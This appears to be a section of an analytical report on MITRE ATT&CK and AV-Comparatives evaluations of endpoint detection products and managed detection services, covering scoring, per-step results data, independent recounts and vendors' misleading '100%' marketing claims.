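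Grouping alerts into cases is also easier in a test than on a customer's network. Almost every genuine alert in a scenario belongs to the same intrusion, so a product that put everything from one day into a single case would appear to have grouped the alerts perfectly. On a large network, this would mix the intrusion with unrelated events and make it harder to find. Testers could check for this problem by running two separate attacks at once and seeing whether the product puts them in different cases. They could also publish the number of cases, the number of alerts in them and the number of harmless events grouped with the attack.

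### How AV-Comparatives separates signal from noise

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing organisation, handles some of these problems differently in its EDR Detection Validation Test. Products run in detection-only mode during a 14-stage attack so that blocking doesn't distort the results (AV-Comparatives, 2026). Separate "signal-to-noise" scenarios show how each product behaves during harmless administrative work.

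MITRE and AV-Comparatives agree that detection is best measured with blocking off, but they handle harmless activity differently. AV-Comparatives puts most of it in separate scenarios, while MITRE mixed it into the attack scenarios in 2024 and 2025 and added the all-benign protection test in 2025. In a separate harmless scenario, every alert is a false positive, so testers don't have to argue about which event caused it. The mixed design is closer to an analyst's work, because the product has to pick out the intruder while other people are using the same network. The two designs measure different things, so a thorough test would include both.

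Unlike MITRE since 2024, AV-Comparatives also distinguishes immediate alerts from telemetry. Its test can therefore show whether a product that raised no alert still recorded the event.

MITRE is more open about publishing results than AV-Comparatives, which certified nine products in May 2026. AV-Comparatives lists only the products that passed and gives the other vendors private feedback, so a buyer cannot tell whether an unlisted product failed or never took part. Keeping bad results private may make vendors more willing to enter, but it also withholds the results that would warn customers about a noisy product.

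## Rounds that test managed detection services

Many companies lack the staff to read the alerts that an EDR product raises. They can buy managed detection and response (MDR), a service in which analysts at an outside provider watch the customer's network, investigate suspicious events, and either advise the customer or act on its behalf. *MDR Series Part 3* (Hollner, 2023) traces the term to a 2016 definition by the research firm Gartner. Before then, most managed security service providers (MSSPs) concentrated on monitoring and reviewing alerts, and often left most of the response to the customer.

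A test of a managed detection service has to cover the analysts as well as their software. Two providers may use the same product and see the same night-time login to a server, but one provider's analyst may dismiss it while the other's calls the customer. Customers pay for that judgement, which the product rounds do not measure.

Buyers seem to have had doubts about the services they were getting. MITRE (2022) cites a 2021 survey in which 68% of respondents used security services and 47% lacked confidence in the services' technology or people. Citing the same research, Critical Start (2022), a provider, puts use at 58% overall and at 68% only among companies with fewer than 5,000 employees.

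### The MSSP category in the APT29 round

MITRE first recorded human analysts' work in a product test, the APT29 round, where it categorized findings from a vendor's analysts as "MSSP". According to Kaspersky, an unlimited number of experts could take part remotely. CrowdStrike's *The Human Element of Detection and Response* reports that 15 of the 21 participants used people in some way, "with wildly varying results".

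The number of MSSP detections was hard to interpret. Suppose a product identifies nine of ten attacker actions by itself. If its analysts report only the tenth, they get one MSSP detection and the customer has everything it needs. If they report all ten, they get ten detections, but nine of the reports repeat what the console already showed. A high count could also mean that the product was weak and people had to make up for it. CrowdStrike concluded that the best number was the smallest one that filled the product's gaps. This conclusion favored CrowdStrike, which had only a few MSSP detections itself, but the count was indeed ambiguous. CrowdStrike also quotes Josh Zelonis, then an analyst at Forrester, who advised readers to ignore the MSSP results.

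The analysts also had an easy task, because they knew which group MITRE was imitating and all the activity on the machines belonged to the attack. Jiang argues that people who know this much can always infer something from the data. He says the category caused too much controversy, and MITRE dropped it from the Carbanak and FIN7 round, along with other parts that relied heavily on manual work. He understood the decision but regretted that buyers could no longer compare the vendors' analyst teams.

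### OilRig, 2022

MITRE Engenuity next designed a separate test for services and withheld the information that had made the MSSP category easy. Iwuozor (2021), in *MITRE Expands Security Testing to Services, Deception Tools & More*, reported that providers would not learn the adversary's identity until the test ended and were not allowed to block the attack or remove the intruder. Critical Start's *The Results Are In* confirms that this closed-book format was new for MITRE, which also withheld the list of possible techniques that vendors get in the product rounds.

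MITRE chose OilRig, a group whose operations match the strategic aims of the Iranian government. The attack had ten steps. An employee opened a malicious document, and the intruder explored the network, stole passwords, moved to the email server and then to a database server, sent copies of the database out of the network, and deleted traces of the attack. The network had only four Windows machines, according to Atos, one of the providers.

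For a week, MITRE acted as a customer. Each provider used its own tools and gave MITRE what it would give any other customer, such as alerts, daily summaries or access to a dashboard. MITRE then judged whether the provider had "reported" each technique. Shread (2022), in *MSSPs Fare Well in First MITRE Evaluations*, quotes the rule that the information had to include enough context to explain the activity, so raw telemetry without analysis did not count.

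MITRE named 16 participants but published results for 15. Trend Micro completed the test, but its team came across sensitive information and told MITRE Engenuity, which withheld the company's results under an agreement between the two.

All 15 providers noticed the intrusion, and 12 of them reported something in every step. Two of the other three had gaps because a web shell, the attacker's foothold on the email server, failed and MITRE could not carry out some of the techniques. The providers differed much more in how many techniques they reported. CrowdStrike reported 73 of 74, or 99%, and Atos 39, or 53%. The median was 83%.

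A provider with a low figure may have left techniques out of its report as well as missed some. MITRE warned that a provider might detect a technique but omit it because it seemed unnecessary or obvious from the rest of the report. Atos says it chose to include only information its customers could act on. A reader cannot tell how many of the 35 missing techniques Atos's analysts noticed without access to what they saw.

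Red Canary, another provider, published a more detailed account of its gaps. Donohue (2022), in *Crude OilRig*, writes that the company's analysts suspected a deceptive email had started the attack but did not report this because they had no direct evidence, so MITRE gave them no credit for the technique. Many customers would probably prefer such caution to a guess. Red Canary also missed the intruder sending a file of stolen passwords out of the network. Donohue calls this the company's "most glaring omission" and explains that most EDR products have an incomplete view of network traffic.

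The missed file also shows how hard it is to test analysts separately from their tools. According to Critical Start, MITRE wanted to focus on how well providers made sense of the attack and leave the question of how well the tools worked to the product rounds. But analysts can't make sense of an event that no sensor recorded. Providers could use other companies' software, and Critical Start says the contract barred them from disclosing which. Donohue nevertheless names Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint as the product that flagged the malicious document. Microsoft's own service, presumably using the same product, reported 70 techniques, while Red Canary reported 62. If both services did use Defender, the difference probably came from the settings, the analysts or their choice of what to pass on. Buyers would need to know every provider's tools to make such comparisons routinely.

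### menuPass and ALPHV/BlackCat, 2024

The second round had 11 participants, eight of which had also entered the first. MITRE (2024) published the results on 18 June. Again, the providers knew neither the adversaries nor the techniques in advance, and they had to turn off protections that might have stopped the attack. MITRE did not assess whether the providers could contain or remove the intruder.

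This time there were two adversaries with overlapping operations. MITRE describes the first, menuPass, as a Chinese espionage group that exploits trust between organisations. It suited this test because it is known for a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' IT. The second was a criminal using ALPHV/BlackCat, ransomware that its makers supplied to affiliates. The victim was an organisation with two subsidiaries whose networks trusted each other. MITRE gave one subsidiary six machines and the other eight, and added a workstation for an outside contractor.

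According to Sophos' *MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations for Managed Services*, the evaluation had 172 substeps, but the results cover only the 43 that MITRE Engenuity considered critical to the attack's success. This reduces the problem of weighting trivial and important actions equally, although it leaves out three-quarters of the attacker's actions.

MITRE also began to classify reports by usefulness. It counted a substep as "reported" if the provider identified it and gave enough context, and as "actionable" if the provider also explained who, what, when, where and why. Bitdefender's *Key Insights From the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations for Managed Services* (2024) gives averages of 80% reported and 65% actionable across all providers, so almost one in five reported substeps lacked some of the information a customer would need to respond. Bitdefender's own figures were 95% and 93%.

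Percentages for actionable reports depend on the denominator. Sophos reported 36 of the 43 substeps (84%) and says that 75% of its detections were actionable. The wording suggests that the 75% refers to those 36, which would make 27 substeps actionable, or 63% of all 43. That is slightly below the average that Bitdefender gives.

The results also included the number of messages each provider sent, which averaged 130 emails and 389 console alerts over five days. Sophos sent 24 emails, while some providers sent more than 300. The count is a rough measure of the customer's workload, since short emails can be easier to act on than long ones, but handling 300 emails about one attack would take up much of the time the service is meant to save.

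### How to read a time to detect

The 2024 results also included each provider's mean time to detect, the average time it took to identify attacker activity and alert the customer. Bitdefender gives 42 minutes as the average for all providers and 24 for itself. Field Effect (2026) reports 11 minutes, and CrowdStrike's *The Protectors Guide to MITRE* claims the fastest time, four minutes.

If a provider reports *k* actions, with delays *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, the mean is:

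Mean time to detect = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

An action that the provider never reports has no delay to include. Unless testers add a penalty for it, a provider can look faster because it missed something difficult, as in this invented example:

| Attacker's action | Provider A's delay | Provider B's delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opens a malicious file | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Steals a password | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
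| Copies files quietly | Never reported | 120 minutes |
| Mean time to detect | 7.5 minutes | 45 minutes |

Provider B appears six times slower on the mean, but it was just as fast on the first two actions and was the only provider to report the third. The mean is therefore informative only alongside the share of actions each provider reported.

A mean can also hide the delay before the first useful warning, which matters most to the customer. Field Effect says it found the first sign of the attack within two minutes, much sooner than its mean suggests. In the OilRig round, the employee downloaded the malicious file at 12:10, and Red Canary's automated notifications began at 12:48. Normally, the same system would also have cut the computer off from the network. The intruder's program first contacted its control server at 14:05, and the tool for stealing passwords arrived at 18:03. A 38-minute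 delay would have been short enough to stop this intruder, but too long to stop one who stole the passwords within ten minutes. Whether a detection is fast enough therefore depends on the pace of the attack, which MITRE sets when it writes the script.

### The third round

Neither completed round tested whether a provider could stop an intruder it had found. MITRE Engenuity announced a third round that would cover response and containment, analysis after the incident, and attacks on cloud services. The call for participation was online by May 2025, but MITRE does not appear to have published any results as of October 2026.

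The round may still be under way. The evidence for this is weak: Field Effect, whose only earlier participation was in the 2024 managed-service round, presents the 2026 evaluations as a test of its MDR service. If MITRE tests containment, it will have to let the attack change in response to what the provider does. In the first two rounds, the red team could continue as planned no matter how good the provider's warning was.

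### What a closed-book test can show

Providers are not told the adversary in advance, so they cannot spend months preparing for one group, as vendors do for the product rounds. The results are therefore better evidence of how a service would handle an attack it did not expect. These rounds also cover decisions that a product test leaves out, such as when to warn the customer, how certain to be before doing so, and which details to mention.

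The secrecy is incomplete, however, because providers know that MITRE bases the attacks on public reports. Red Canary's analysts suspected OilRig early, because the intruder's program had the same name as one the group had used and the malicious file came from a web address that alluded to a Persian poem. They also knew that MITRE usually imitates well-known groups. A second piece of malware made them almost certain. Donohue acknowledges that knowing MITRE's habits made the group easier to identify and that some doubt would have remained in a real case, since other attackers could have used the same tools.

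BlackBerry (2024) says that in the next round its analysts identified both adversaries at the earliest stages. Once analysts know which group they are facing, they can look up what it usually does next, which gives them part of the advantage that the closed-book format was supposed to remove. MITRE could make identification harder by mixing the habits of several groups or planting misleading clues, but the test would then be somewhat less realistic.

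The analysts also know that they are being tested and which customer is the tester. A provider can assign its best people to that customer for the week, whereas an ordinary customer competes with many others for attention. The small test networks make it even easier to focus. The analysts cannot investigate quite as they normally would. Donohue says that in a real intrusion they would have worked with the customer to find out how the attacker got in. The results are probably closer to a service's best performance than to its usual one.

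A customer can get more realistic evidence by hiring a red team to attack its network without telling the provider's analysts. This tests the service under ordinary staffing and amid the customer's own background activity, but the results are hard to compare with anyone else's. In the 2021 survey, 53% of respondents said they conducted offensive tests of services before choosing one, compared with 59% for products.

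Human analysts would make an AI intrusion test more realistic too, since a company's defence depends on whether somebody acts on an alert. But they would also make the results harder to interpret, because they remember earlier attacks and testers can't reset them between runs as they can a product. If the same team faces two AI agents in turn, the second may look easier to catch only because the team learned from the first. Testers would need a new team for each run, or many teams that face the agents in different orders. Either way, they would need enough runs to separate the agents' stealth from the analysts' skill.

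## What is published for each step, and what outsiders found in it

MITRE publishes separate pages for each product it tests. Readers can look up what a product showed when the red team stole a password, for example, instead of relying on a total. Outsiders have also downloaded the results and analysed them in ways MITRE does not.

### What a results page contains

MITRE Engenuity (2022) describes the layout in a guide to the Wizard Spider and Sandworm results. The reader picks a product, then an adversary and a scenario. The scenario page opens with a series of screenshots that summarise how the attack looked in the product's console. Below them is a table with a row for every substep, which gives:

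- the ATT&CK tactic and technique,
- the detection category and any modifiers,
- the detection criterion, which sets out what the product had to show,
- the data sources behind the detection,
- screenshots of the evidence.

The data sources help distinguish detections that look alike. CyCraft's *Your Complete Introductory Guide to Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluation Results* gives the example of two telemetry detections, one from monitoring files and one from recording the instructions a program started with. MITRE settled the list of sources only after running the tests. CyCraft also warns readers not to confuse "not applicable" with "none". In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, a vendor that opted out of Linux faced 162 substeps, and the other 12 are marked "not applicable" on its page.

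The protection results have their own table. Its colours show whether, at each substep, the red team succeeded, the product stopped the action, or the action went untested because the product had already contained the attack.

Each product's results are also available in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. MITRE Engenuity recommends the JSON file to "advanced users" who want to do their own analysis.

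### One substep from the APT3 round

In substep 11.B.1 of the APT3 round, the attackers' program on the victim's computer connected to their control server through port 443. This is the numbered network channel that encrypted web traffic usually uses, so the connection resembled ordinary browsing. MITRE listed this step under the technique "commonly used port" and the tactic "command and control".

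MITRE gave CrowdStrike's product the category "telemetry" with the modifier "tainted". It explained in a note that the product had recorded PowerShell making the connection, and that a red icon in the console linked PowerShell to an earlier, high-severity alert. CrowdStrike later used this substep to show customers what tainted telemetry looks like.

The product did not flag the connection itself as suspicious, so only the note and the modifier show that an analyst could have reached it from the earlier alert. In the visibility figure, the substep counts the same as a record with no link to any alert.

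The 12 products in that round varied widely on this one action:

| Highest category for substep 11.B.1 | Products |
|---|---|
| Specific behaviour | Endgame, McAfee |
| General behaviour | FireEye, Palo Alto Networks |
| Enrichment | Carbon Black, Cybereason |
| Telemetry | CounterTack, CrowdStrike, F-Secure, Microsoft, SentinelOne |
| None | RSA |

FireEye's result came from a report by its analysts and has the modifier "delayed". According to a note on RSA's "none", the product showed network connections over port 443, but the evidence did not count as a detection. *MITRE EDR Eval*, an outsider's program for extracting the APT3 results, quotes the rule that MITRE could attach notes and screenshots to a "none" if the product had shown data that was not directly relevant to the action.

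### How Shen and colleagues rebuilt the attacks

The most thorough outside analysis is by Shen and colleagues, whose scoring formulas and trend figures appeared earlier. They used all the enterprise results published up to 2022, about 16,400 detections from 37 vendors:

| Round | Products | Substeps | Detections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| APT3 | 12 | 136 | 1,970 |
| APT29 | 21 | 134 | 3,982 |
| Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 | 174 | 7,350 |
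| Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 | 109 | 3,098 |

The researchers mainly criticize MITRE for listing an attack as a sequence of separate actions, although defenders have to work out how those actions are related. A file download may look harmless until an analyst sees that the same file later searched for passwords. They therefore turned the 2022 round's scenarios into graphs of cause and effect.

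The results pages name techniques but don't fully explain how one action led to the next, so Shen and colleagues took that information from the public emulation plans. They first set aside techniques that only describe a feature of an action, such as the encryption of a connection. They then made each remaining action a point in a graph, and connected two points if the earlier action started a program that carried out the later one, or wrote a file that the later one read.

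To test a product, they kept only the actions it had shown and counted the connected pieces that remained. Let *c* be that number and *h* the number of separate chains in the full attack:

- If *c* > *h*, the product missed a link and at least one chain broke apart.
- If *c* < *h*, at least one chain is missing altogether.
- If *c* = *h*, the pieces still have to be compared with the real chains, because a broken chain and a missing one could cancel out.

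The 2022 attack involved six computers, one of which ran Linux, so *h* was six for products with Linux support and five for the eight without it. Five products had results that fell into more than *h* pieces: Rapid7 (13), Cylance (11) and Cisco (ten), and, among those without Linux support, Deep Instinct (nine) and ReaQta (six). The other 25 of the 30 products (83%) passed.

Shen and colleagues conclude that most vendors can see how the steps of an attack are connected. This is somewhat generous, because the researchers connected the steps themselves using the attacker's script. A pass means that a product recorded enough for someone to reconstruct the chain, not necessarily that its console did so for the analyst. SentinelOne's screenshots showed the chain as a graph, while Deep Instinct's showed no such graph.

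### Why one missing link can matter more than several other misses

The first Wizard Spider scenario shows what the graph adds. An employee opens a Word document from an email, and code in the document downloads a malicious library, a file of program code that other software can load and run. This is a simplified version of the attack:

| Step | Attacker's action | Follows from step |
|---:|---|---:|
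| 1 | The employee opens the document | – |
| 2 | Word loads another library | 1 |
| 3 | Code in the document downloads the malicious library | 1 |
| 4 | A standard Windows program loads the malicious library | 3 |
| 5 | The library contacts the attackers' server | 4 |
| 6 | It changes a setting so that it survives a restart | 4 |
| 7 | It lists the programs that are running | 4 |
| 8 | It downloads a second library to search Outlook for passwords | 4 |

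Suppose Product A misses only step 4. Its visibility is 88% (seven of eight steps), but nothing connects the document with what the library did afterwards. Under the researchers' rules, the graph splits into five pieces, with steps 1 to 3 together and steps 5, 6, 7 and 8 each separate. Product B misses steps 2, 6 and 7, so its visibility is only 63%, but its graph stays in one piece because no other step depended on those three.

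An analyst with Product B can trace the search for passwords back to the email and then look for other employees who received it. An analyst with Product A sees more of the attack but may not find out how it began.

Counting the pieces exaggerates the difference a little. Product A may have recorded that the same program carried out steps 5 to 8, which would leave two pieces to connect instead of five. Its analyst could also guess the connection from the timing, especially on a test network where little else is happening. Product B's misses matter too, because its analyst doesn't know about step 6, so the malicious library could start again after someone believes they have cleaned the computer. The graph is therefore best used alongside visibility, to find which misses deserve attention.

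### Whether products acted on what they saw

Shen and colleagues used the protection tests to examine whether products responded to the attack chain as a whole. For two attacks, they chose the point where the intruder's malicious intent was evident, then checked whether each product had blocked the attack by then. They considered a much earlier block aggressive, with a risk of stopping legitimate work, and a later one too slow.

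In the Word attack, they placed this point where the document downloads and runs the malicious files. By then, 19 of the 22 products had blocked the attack, most of them as soon as the employee opened the document. The other three blocked it later or not at all, although all had recorded a connected chain.

The second attack began less conspicuously, when an intruder logged in remotely using a stolen password. The intruder then downloaded and ran a program derived from the TrickBot malware. Only half of the products stopped the program when it started and contacted its control server. Most of the others stopped it only once it was collecting information about the system. As in the Word attack, 21 of 22 products eventually blocked this one, so the overall protection rate of 95.5% does not reflect the delay. The researchers suggest that poorer visibility partly explains the delay, since only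 64% of products could see the third step.

They attribute late blocks to a failure to combine evidence, or to products that need a long chain of steps before their confidence is high enough to block. The results can't distinguish these explanations from deliberate caution by the vendor. A product might connect all the steps correctly and still wait, because its vendor considers a mistaken block worse than a short delay.

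Their argument that products need to see the wider chain of steps also rests on four protection tests. MITRE built these from steps that had been part of one continuous attack in the detection round, so products had less earlier activity to go on. Protection rates in three of them were 73%, 55% and 68%. The lowest was for a test with only two actions, which copied the contents of the disk and the Windows registry.

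The drop fits the researchers' explanation, but the fourth isolated test had a rate of 91%. The three tests with low rates also used quieter methods that resembled an administrator's work, so isolation, stealth or both could explain the low rates. MITRE would have to run the same actions both in isolation and as part of the full attack to show how much each factor contributed.

Shen and colleagues also looked for signs that products use what happens on one machine to protect another, and found none. The second and third protection tests used the same tools and similar methods on different machines, but the protection rate fell from 95.5% to 73%. Only nine of the 17 products tested on Linux blocked the attack, although it followed much the same pattern as those on Windows.

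### Which actions are hard to see, and which are hard to judge

The researchers pooled all vendors' results so they could study techniques as well as products. In the 2022 round, three-quarters of the products showed more than 80% of the attack steps, and every product showed every instance of 15 techniques. Many of these techniques involved looking up or changing system settings.

A technique can be hard to detect for two different reasons, as these figures from the Carbanak and FIN7 round show:

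| Technique | Visible | Flagged as suspicious when visible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Looking for shared network folders | 100% | 90.1% |
| Collecting email | 95.2% | 37.5% |
| Misusing another user's access rights | 42.9% | 80.6% |
| Sending data out through the control channel | 43.7% | 22.6% |

Nearly all products recorded the collection of email, but most did not flag it, because employees open and copy emails all the time. Fewer than half recorded the misuse of access rights, but those that did usually flagged it as malicious. Vendors could flag email collection more often by connecting it with the rest of the attack, but they would need better sensors to record the misuse of access rights.

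Network traffic was another weak point in that round. More than 80% of products recorded the basic connections the attackers used to control their programs, but only about 40% recorded what kind of communication ran over a connection. The researchers infer that most products logged the connection without examining its content.

The detections also became more detailed. The median confidence score across techniques, which is higher for detections with more context, rose from 50% in the APT29 round to 72% in the next round and 88% in 2022. The last increase may be partly because, from 2022 on, MITRE kept only the most detailed detection for each substep. Shen and colleagues also link better detection to the number of data sources in the results, which grew from nine to 25 and then 41. This evidence is weak because it covers only three rounds and MITRE changed how it classified the sources.

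### Independent recounts

Eight days after MITRE published the first APT3 results, *A Closer Look at MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation Data* (Perotti and Pinch, 2018) presented a public database built from the JSON files. Perotti and Pinch, who work for the consultancy Security Risk Advisors, had found no easy way to compare the seven products on MITRE's website.

The first count covered any kind of detection, including telemetry. Only four of the 56 techniques went undetected by every product, and MITRE had not directly tested two of those four. CrowdStrike had the most detections and SentinelOne was a close second. The second count covered only the two alert categories, general behaviour and specific behaviour. CrowdStrike still came first, but SentinelOne dropped to last.

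Perotti and Pinch consider both counts defensible because organisations differ in how much they use telemetry, and they advise against treating either list as a ranking of quality. Their database also combines results by technique, so a product that detected one instance of a technique and missed another can look the same as a product that detected both.

Forrester's Josh Zelonis published his own scripts for counting the APT3 results. Elastic's *Here's How We Do The Numbers* builds on them to compare products by how much they missed, whether they could find the missed activity later, and how useful their detections were. Elastic sells a competing product, but it also published its scripts, so readers can check the calculation.

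Forrester's *Winning MITRE ATT&CK, Losing Sight of Customers* reports that Zelonis later updated his code for new results and added a spreadsheet for people who do not want to run it. For the APT29 round, MITRE also added a side-by-side comparison of vendors and a data analysis tool to its website.

All of these analyses depended on results for individual actions. If MITRE had published only a percentage for each product, nobody could have shown that SentinelOne drops from second place to last under a different definition of a detection, and Shen and colleagues could not have checked CrowdStrike's advertised 100% against the substeps. A list of certified products, such as the one AV-Comparatives publishes, allows even less analysis. Outsiders also could not do this kind of analysis on an AI intrusion test that published only how far the agent got.

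### The limits of open data

MITRE leaves the interpretation of its results to readers. Trend Micro sums up the policy as "we do the tests, you interpret the data" and suggests that it lets MITRE avoid disputes with vendors and lets security teams that work differently look for different things. Both reasons are sensible, but readers who can't interpret the data themselves may turn to the vendors, who have an interest in the conclusion.

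Forrester reports that many of the practitioners it talks to struggle to understand the results, both because there is so much data and because MITRE doesn't judge which outcomes are better. The 2022 round had 30 products and 109 substeps, which makes 3,270 results. At two minutes per result, including screenshots, a buyer would need 109 hours to read them all, or more than three and a half hours for a single product.

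MITRE Engenuity's guide offers limited help with this. It explains where to click and advises readers to concentrate on more detailed detections, but for the screenshots it suggests questions such as "Do you like what you see?" Its section on the configuration page repeats the list of things to look for in the detection results, so readers don't learn how to tell a product's normal settings from special ones. The guide does say that the results should be only one factor in a purchase decision, along with cost, staff and other requirements.

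MITRE could publish more guidance without choosing a single ranking. It could show how the order of products changes under several definitions of detection, or mark the substeps on which later actions depend. Readers could still disagree about what matters most. Chelmo more modestly proposes that MITRE present its official findings in a webcast on the day of release.

In January 2026, about a month after the 2025 results came out, Chelmo wrote that the JSON file was inaccessible. Without it, outsiders would have to copy thousands of results from the website before they could recount them. He also complained that the presentation changes every year, so scripts written for one round may need repairs for the next.

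Even complete files leave out the underlying logs. Shen and colleagues wanted these so that developers could test new detection software on the same attacks. Outsiders who doubt a detection category can look at the screenshots, but they cannot search the console for evidence MITRE or the vendor missed.

Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the test. They can replay the attack, but they would need the same version of the commercial product that MITRE tested, with the same settings. Vendors keep updating their software and detection rules, and some published too little about their settings for anyone to copy them. A replay may give a different result because of an error in the original test, a change in the product or a difference in the setup, and the published data will often not be enough to tell which.

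## How vendors turn unranked results into claims of victory

MITRE leaves readers to interpret its results, and vendors usually do so first. They see preliminary results during the review, so they can have their publicity ready on the day of release. Within minutes of the release of the Carbanak and FIN7 results in April 2021, a vendor emailed Forrester claiming to have "dominated" the evaluation. TechSpective (2025) describes a yearly ritual in which every well-known vendor finds some way to claim victory, and compares these claims to baseball statistics too narrow to prove much.

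### MITRE's policy and its rules for publicity

MITRE Engenuity says the evaluations are "not a competitive analysis" and gives no scores, rankings or ratings. MITRE's main reason is that organisations have different needs and should decide for themselves which product suits them. Lex Crumpton of MITRE also told Dark Reading that the evaluations are a joint effort with vendors to improve defences.

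Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* supports the policy with an example. One technique in the test was searching through files and folders, which employees do all day. Some security teams would want an alert every time, while others would rather the product record the activity without alerting them. A ranking by number of alerts would favour the first preference, although the second is just as reasonable.

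MITRE also restricts what vendors may say through its *Citation Policy*, updated on 30 January 2025. Vendors must submit all publicity about the evaluations for approval and allow at least three business days for a reply, though journalists do not need approval. Vendors may not use words such as "won", "scored", "ranked" or "dominated", comment on other participants' results, or cite metrics that MITRE did not assess. They must also make clear that any judgement of performance is their own. If a vendor breaks the rules, MITRE can remove that vendor's results from publication and exclude it from future rounds.

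Vendors had used some of the banned words in earlier publicity. CrowdStrike announced its "dominance" in the APT29 round, and after the Turla round it published a page headed "CrowdStrike dominates MITRE evaluations". After the 2025 round, SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* noted that vendors avoided declaring outright victory, but several advertised 100% detection and protection.

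A few vendors still came close to declaring victory. ESET wrote that it had "tied for first place" in protection, while Cybereason claimed "perfect scores" and contrasted itself with vendors that "fall short". It is unclear whether MITRE approved these statements. Either MITRE applied its own rules loosely or the vendors ignored its approval process.

### CrowdStrike's 100% in the Carbanak and FIN7 round

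On the day the Carbanak and FIN7 results came out, CrowdStrike (2021) announced "comprehensive detection" in every stage of the evaluation. In a longer article, CrowdStrike claimed "100% detection coverage" because its product had raised alerts in each of the 20 steps.

Those 20 steps contained 174 substeps. Shen and colleagues checked the claim against MITRE's results and found that the product had missed 22 substeps. Of the 152 it did show, 88 had no alarm. The number of substeps with an alarm was therefore:

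174 − 22 − 88 = 64

That is 37% of the 174 substeps. Shen and colleagues conclude that the company's claim does not align with the results. Their conclusion is a little too strong, because CrowdStrike said openly that it was counting steps, and a product can raise alerts in all 20 steps but none for most substeps. But "100% detection coverage" sounds as if the product detected everything the attacker did.

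Counting by steps makes a high percentage very easy to reach. A product needs only one alert per step, so 20 well-placed alerts, covering 11% of the substeps, would be enough for 100%. Suppose a product raises an alert for a share *q* of substeps, its alerts are spread at random, and each step has *k* substeps. The chance that a given step contains at least one alert is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

The round had about nine substeps per step. With *q* at 37%, the chance of at least one alert in a step is 98%. Even a product that raised alerts for only 20% of substeps would cover about 87% of steps. These figures are rough because real steps differ in length and alerts tend to cluster, but they show why almost any reasonable product looks good when the vendor counts steps.

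In the same article, CrowdStrike defended its approach by arguing that analysts have no time to search through large numbers of alerts, and said its product had cut separate alerts by 90% by combining them into incidents. It also noted that the test lacked the background noise of a working network. This is a fair objection to judging products by their number of alerts, especially since MITRE did not yet measure false positives or alert volume. An analyst who receives one clear alert in each step will probably notice the intrusion. But the argument supports a claim such as "an alert in every step", and CrowdStrike could have given the substep results next to it. The article mentions the 174 substeps but not how many the product detected.

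The units CrowdStrike reported also changed with its results. For the APT29 round, it advertised 100% across 19 "attack phases". After the Turla round, it claimed 100% across both the 19 steps and the 143 substeps.

### The same round in other vendors' publicity

Other vendors reported their results in the Carbanak and FIN7 round as the number of substeps for which their products had shown at least telemetry. WithSecure's *Carbanak+FIN7* reports 152 of 174, the same number that Shen and colleagues found for CrowdStrike. SentinelOne's *MITRE ATT&CK Framework (Engenuity)* reports all 174. Trend Micro advertised 96% "attack coverage" and explained on another page that this meant visibility of 167 substeps.

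| Vendor | Advertised figure | Visible substeps |
|---|---|---:|
| CrowdStrike | 100% detection coverage, by step | 152 of 174 (87%) |
| SentinelOne | 100% visibility | 174 of 174 (100%) |
| Trend Micro | 96% attack coverage | 167 of 174 (96%) |
| WithSecure | 87% visibility | 152 of 174 (87%) |

A buyer who compared only the advertised figures would have put CrowdStrike level with SentinelOne and 13 percentage points ahead of WithSecure. By visibility, CrowdStrike was level with WithSecure and behind the other two vendors.

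Trend Micro's "attack coverage" figure includes substeps with only telemetry, although the term could easily lead a reader to expect an alert. SentinelOne reported both its total coverage and the share of substeps with alerts or other analysis, which was 159 of 174, or 91%.

SentinelOne also advertised that none of its detections were delayed or depended on configuration changes. Most of its competitors could not claim this, since Jiang found delayed detections for 21 of the 29 vendors and configuration changes for 24. A vendor can omit these modifiers and still quote an accurate detection total.

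Vendors can also claim 100% in the same round with different denominators. For 2024, Channel Post MEA's *SentinelOne Again Sets the Standard In MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations* gives SentinelOne's result as 80 of 80, while Cynet's *2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Results Explained* reports 77 of 77. Cynet's *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* argues that substeps marked "not applicable" should count neither as detections nor as misses. That is fair if the test itself went wrong, but if the product does not support an operating system, customers who use that system need to know which substeps the vendor left out.

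### The 100% claims of 2025

In the 2025 round, 62 of the 90 substeps belonged to the Scattered Spider scenario, which included cloud attacks, and 28 to the Mustang Panda scenario, which took place on Windows computers. Several vendors again claimed 100%, but most explained somewhere on the page or in a footnote what the figure covered.

Sophos, for example, claims "100% detection" with a footnote that limits the claim to the run after configuration changes. Trend Micro's *Trend Vision One™ Stacks Up Against Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda* states the same limit in its main text. WatchGuard claimed "100% step detection across the entire evaluation" in its press release. Footnotes on its website limit this result to the Windows scenario.

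| Vendor | Detection claim | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Cynet | 100% visibility and technique-level coverage | 90 of 90 substeps in the initial run |
| Cybereason | 100% detection | 90 of 90 substeps without configuration changes |
| CrowdStrike | 100% detection at technique level | Chart shows results "after all execution runs" |
| Sophos | 100% detection | 90 of 90 substeps after configuration changes, 86 of them at technique level |
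| Trend Micro | 100% analytic coverage "across all major attack steps" | Steps, after configuration changes |
| WatchGuard | 100% step detection | Steps in the Windows scenario; 27 of its 28 substeps after configuration changes |

IT-Administrator's strict count, which leaves out general detections and configuration changes, is an independent check on the vendors' claims. Only three products reached 89 or 90 substeps, so at least three of the six vendors in the table did not. Cynet's and Cybereason's claims are consistent with their being two of the three. CrowdStrike may be the third, since IT-Administrator reports that all three had no false alarms and CrowdStrike also claims none. But the magazine does not name the products, and CrowdStrike's caption does not show how many detections it had before any configuration changes.

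WatchGuard detected 27 substeps, which is 96% of the Windows scenario but only 30% of the whole round. The other 62 substeps may have been outside the part of the test it entered, in which case they were not misses. Even so, "the entire evaluation" is a misleading description of a result for fewer than a third of the substeps.

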